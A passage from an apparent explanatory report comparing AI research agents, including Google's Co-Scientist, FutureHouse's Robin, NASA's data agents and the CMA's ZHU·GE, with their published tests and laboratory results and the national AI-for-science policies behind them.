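In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) also asked human experts to rank proposals from Co-Scientist and three ordinary language models on 11 research goals. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. Random ranking would give an average of 2.5, so its lead was small.

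The laboratory tests are more convincing. The team asked Co-Scientist for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer, but that no laboratory evidence yet supported using against it. Experts chose three of its suggestions, and one, KIRA6, clearly inhibited leukemia cells. It reached half its maximum effect at 10 nanomolar in one leukemia cell line and at 180 nanomolar in a line of normal cells. The 18-fold difference suggests that a dose might kill the cancer and spare healthy cells.

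The results for the other cell lines are less favorable. Two of the four leukemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so KIRA6 harmed the normal cells at much lower concentrations than these cancers. Gottweis and colleagues suggest that it may work best against certain types of the disease. They also stress that success in cell cultures does not guarantee success in patients.

### FutureHouse's Robin

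Robin also analyzes the results of experiments that people carry out. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) used the system to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed drugs that might help cells behind the retina absorb and clear debris. Researchers tested a first set of drugs in the laboratory, and Robin used the results to suggest more.

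The best drug in the second round was ripasudil, a treatment for glaucoma. Robin calculated that it increased the cells' uptake by 650%, while a human analysis found an increase of 75%. Both analyses support the drug, but Robin's figure is almost nine times as large.

Anyone analyzing such data has to decide which signals come from single, living cells. Different choices may explain part of the gap, although Robin can repeat an analysis ten times and look for a consensus. A climate agent makes a similar choice when it decides how much rain counts as "heavy," so it should report how much its result changes with another threshold.

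According to *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), the version in *Nature* adds a second drug candidate, KL001, which nobody has yet used in humans. Ripasudil and KL001 would still need further preclinical tests and clinical trials for this disease.

### NASA's agents

NASA is the closest parallel to the CMA among these developers because it is a public agency with a huge archive of Earth observations. *Accelerated Knowledge Discovery*, by Ramachandran, Bugbee and Barnabe-Moreno, sets out a plan for AI to automate data analysis, hypothesis generation and reporting at NASA. The plan's goal is much like ZHU·GE's.

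One of this project's agents only helps people find Earth science datasets in NASA's catalog, according to NASA's *Earth Science Data Search · CMR Agent*, and leaves the decisions to them. For the Yangtze question, it might suggest several ocean temperature records, and the researcher would choose one and do the analysis. This is a sensible place to start because a scientist can judge a suggested dataset much more quickly than a finished study.

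NASA's science divisions presented various agents at a meeting in September 2026. One session covered how groups could share and review each other's tools and methods, according to NASA's *2026 Data Repositories Meeting Agenda* (2026).

### What is distinctive about ZHU·GE?

| System | Developer | Field | Data | Simulations or physical experiments | Who may use it | Published tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
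| ZHU·GE | CMA and Shanghai AI Laboratory | Earth system | 11 petabytes, including 1 from the CMA | "Experiments" of an unspecified kind | CMA units first, then alliance members | None at launch |
| Zephyrus | UC San Diego | Weather | ERA5 | Simple atmospheric simulations | Anyone (public code) | 2,230 questions |
| Earthquake science agent | China Earthquake Administration and partners | Earthquakes | Official catalogs and station recordings | None reported | Specialists can apply for a trial | 98.5% accuracy, method not explained |
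| Panshi | CAS and partners | Many sciences | 90 petabytes in 2025 | Simulations on supercomputers | More than 50 CAS institutes | Results reported by CAS |
| Co-Scientist | Google | Mainly biology | Scientific literature and databases | People run the experiments | Researchers can register; some companies have a preview | Expert rankings and laboratory tests |
| Robin | FutureHouse | Biology | Literature and experimental results | People run the experiments | Anyone (public code) | Laboratory tests |
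| Data search agent | NASA | Earth science | NASA's data catalog | None | Users of the catalog | None reported |

Much of ZHU·GE's basic design is common. All of these systems take requests in ordinary language and connect a language model to data or tools, and several can plan a series of steps and revise their work. ZHU·GE's total amount of data is also unexceptional, since Panshi had far more in 2025.

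ZHU·GE's most distinctive feature is its access to the CMA's own archive, including data the agency has not released to the public. Zephyrus uses ERA5, which anyone can download. The earthquake agent and NASA's search agent also draw on their agencies' records, but their reported tasks do not include running a whole study. Other weather services may be building similar agents.

The CMA is also well placed to use the results. If ZHU·GE finds a better way to predict summer rain, the CMA can use it to make forecasts and compare them with the weather that follows. Google and FutureHouse, by contrast, need years of medical trials to find out whether a proposed drug helps patients.

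ZHU·GE's developers, unlike most of the others, have published no tests of their system. They could start with the Zephyrus questions, which use public data, so they could publish the score without releasing restricted records. The score would show how reliably ZHU·GE handles ordinary weather data, though not whether it can make discoveries.

### The policies behind these systems

China's State Council issued its "AI+" plan on 26 August 2025 and put science and technology first among six areas of action. 科技导报 summarizes three directions for this area:

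- speed up discovery with scientific AI models, smarter research facilities and open, high-quality datasets
- use AI to connect research more closely with engineering and products
- adapt the methods of philosophy and the social sciences to work with AI

The plan sets priorities for government bodies but does not give ZHU·GE or Panshi a budget. ZHU·GE fits the first two directions well because it is meant to speed up research and bring the results into daily forecasting. Its restricted data fit the call for open datasets less well. The Aocang S&T Corpus, a national collection of scientific data for AI, fits that call better. CAS's National Science Library and nearly 100 research institutions developed it, according to China Daily's *China unveils corpus to push advanced tech research* (2026). Li reports that China's five-year plan for 2026–30 also calls for the full implementation of "AI+."

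The US Genesis Mission aims to combine the country's research infrastructure and use AI to speed up scientific breakthroughs, according to 新华社. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. The order directs the department to connect supercomputers, scientific data and AI systems in one platform, but Congress has to fund it. NASA has since joined and plans to contribute data and technical expertise, according to OrangeSlices AI's *NASA Joins Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI-Driven Discovery*.

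The mission also includes agents from private companies. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) reports that US national laboratories are trying a version of Co-Scientist through the mission. In China, by contrast, public institutions led the development of both ZHU·GE and Panshi.

In October 2025, the European Commission adopted a strategy for AI in science. Its pilot program, RAISE, is meant to pool computing power, data, researchers and funding from across Europe for developing AI and applying it to research. The Commission also planned to spend €600 million from its research program, Horizon Europe, on giving scientists better access to computing. Developers of a European weather agent could benefit, but they would have to compete with researchers in other fields for these resources.
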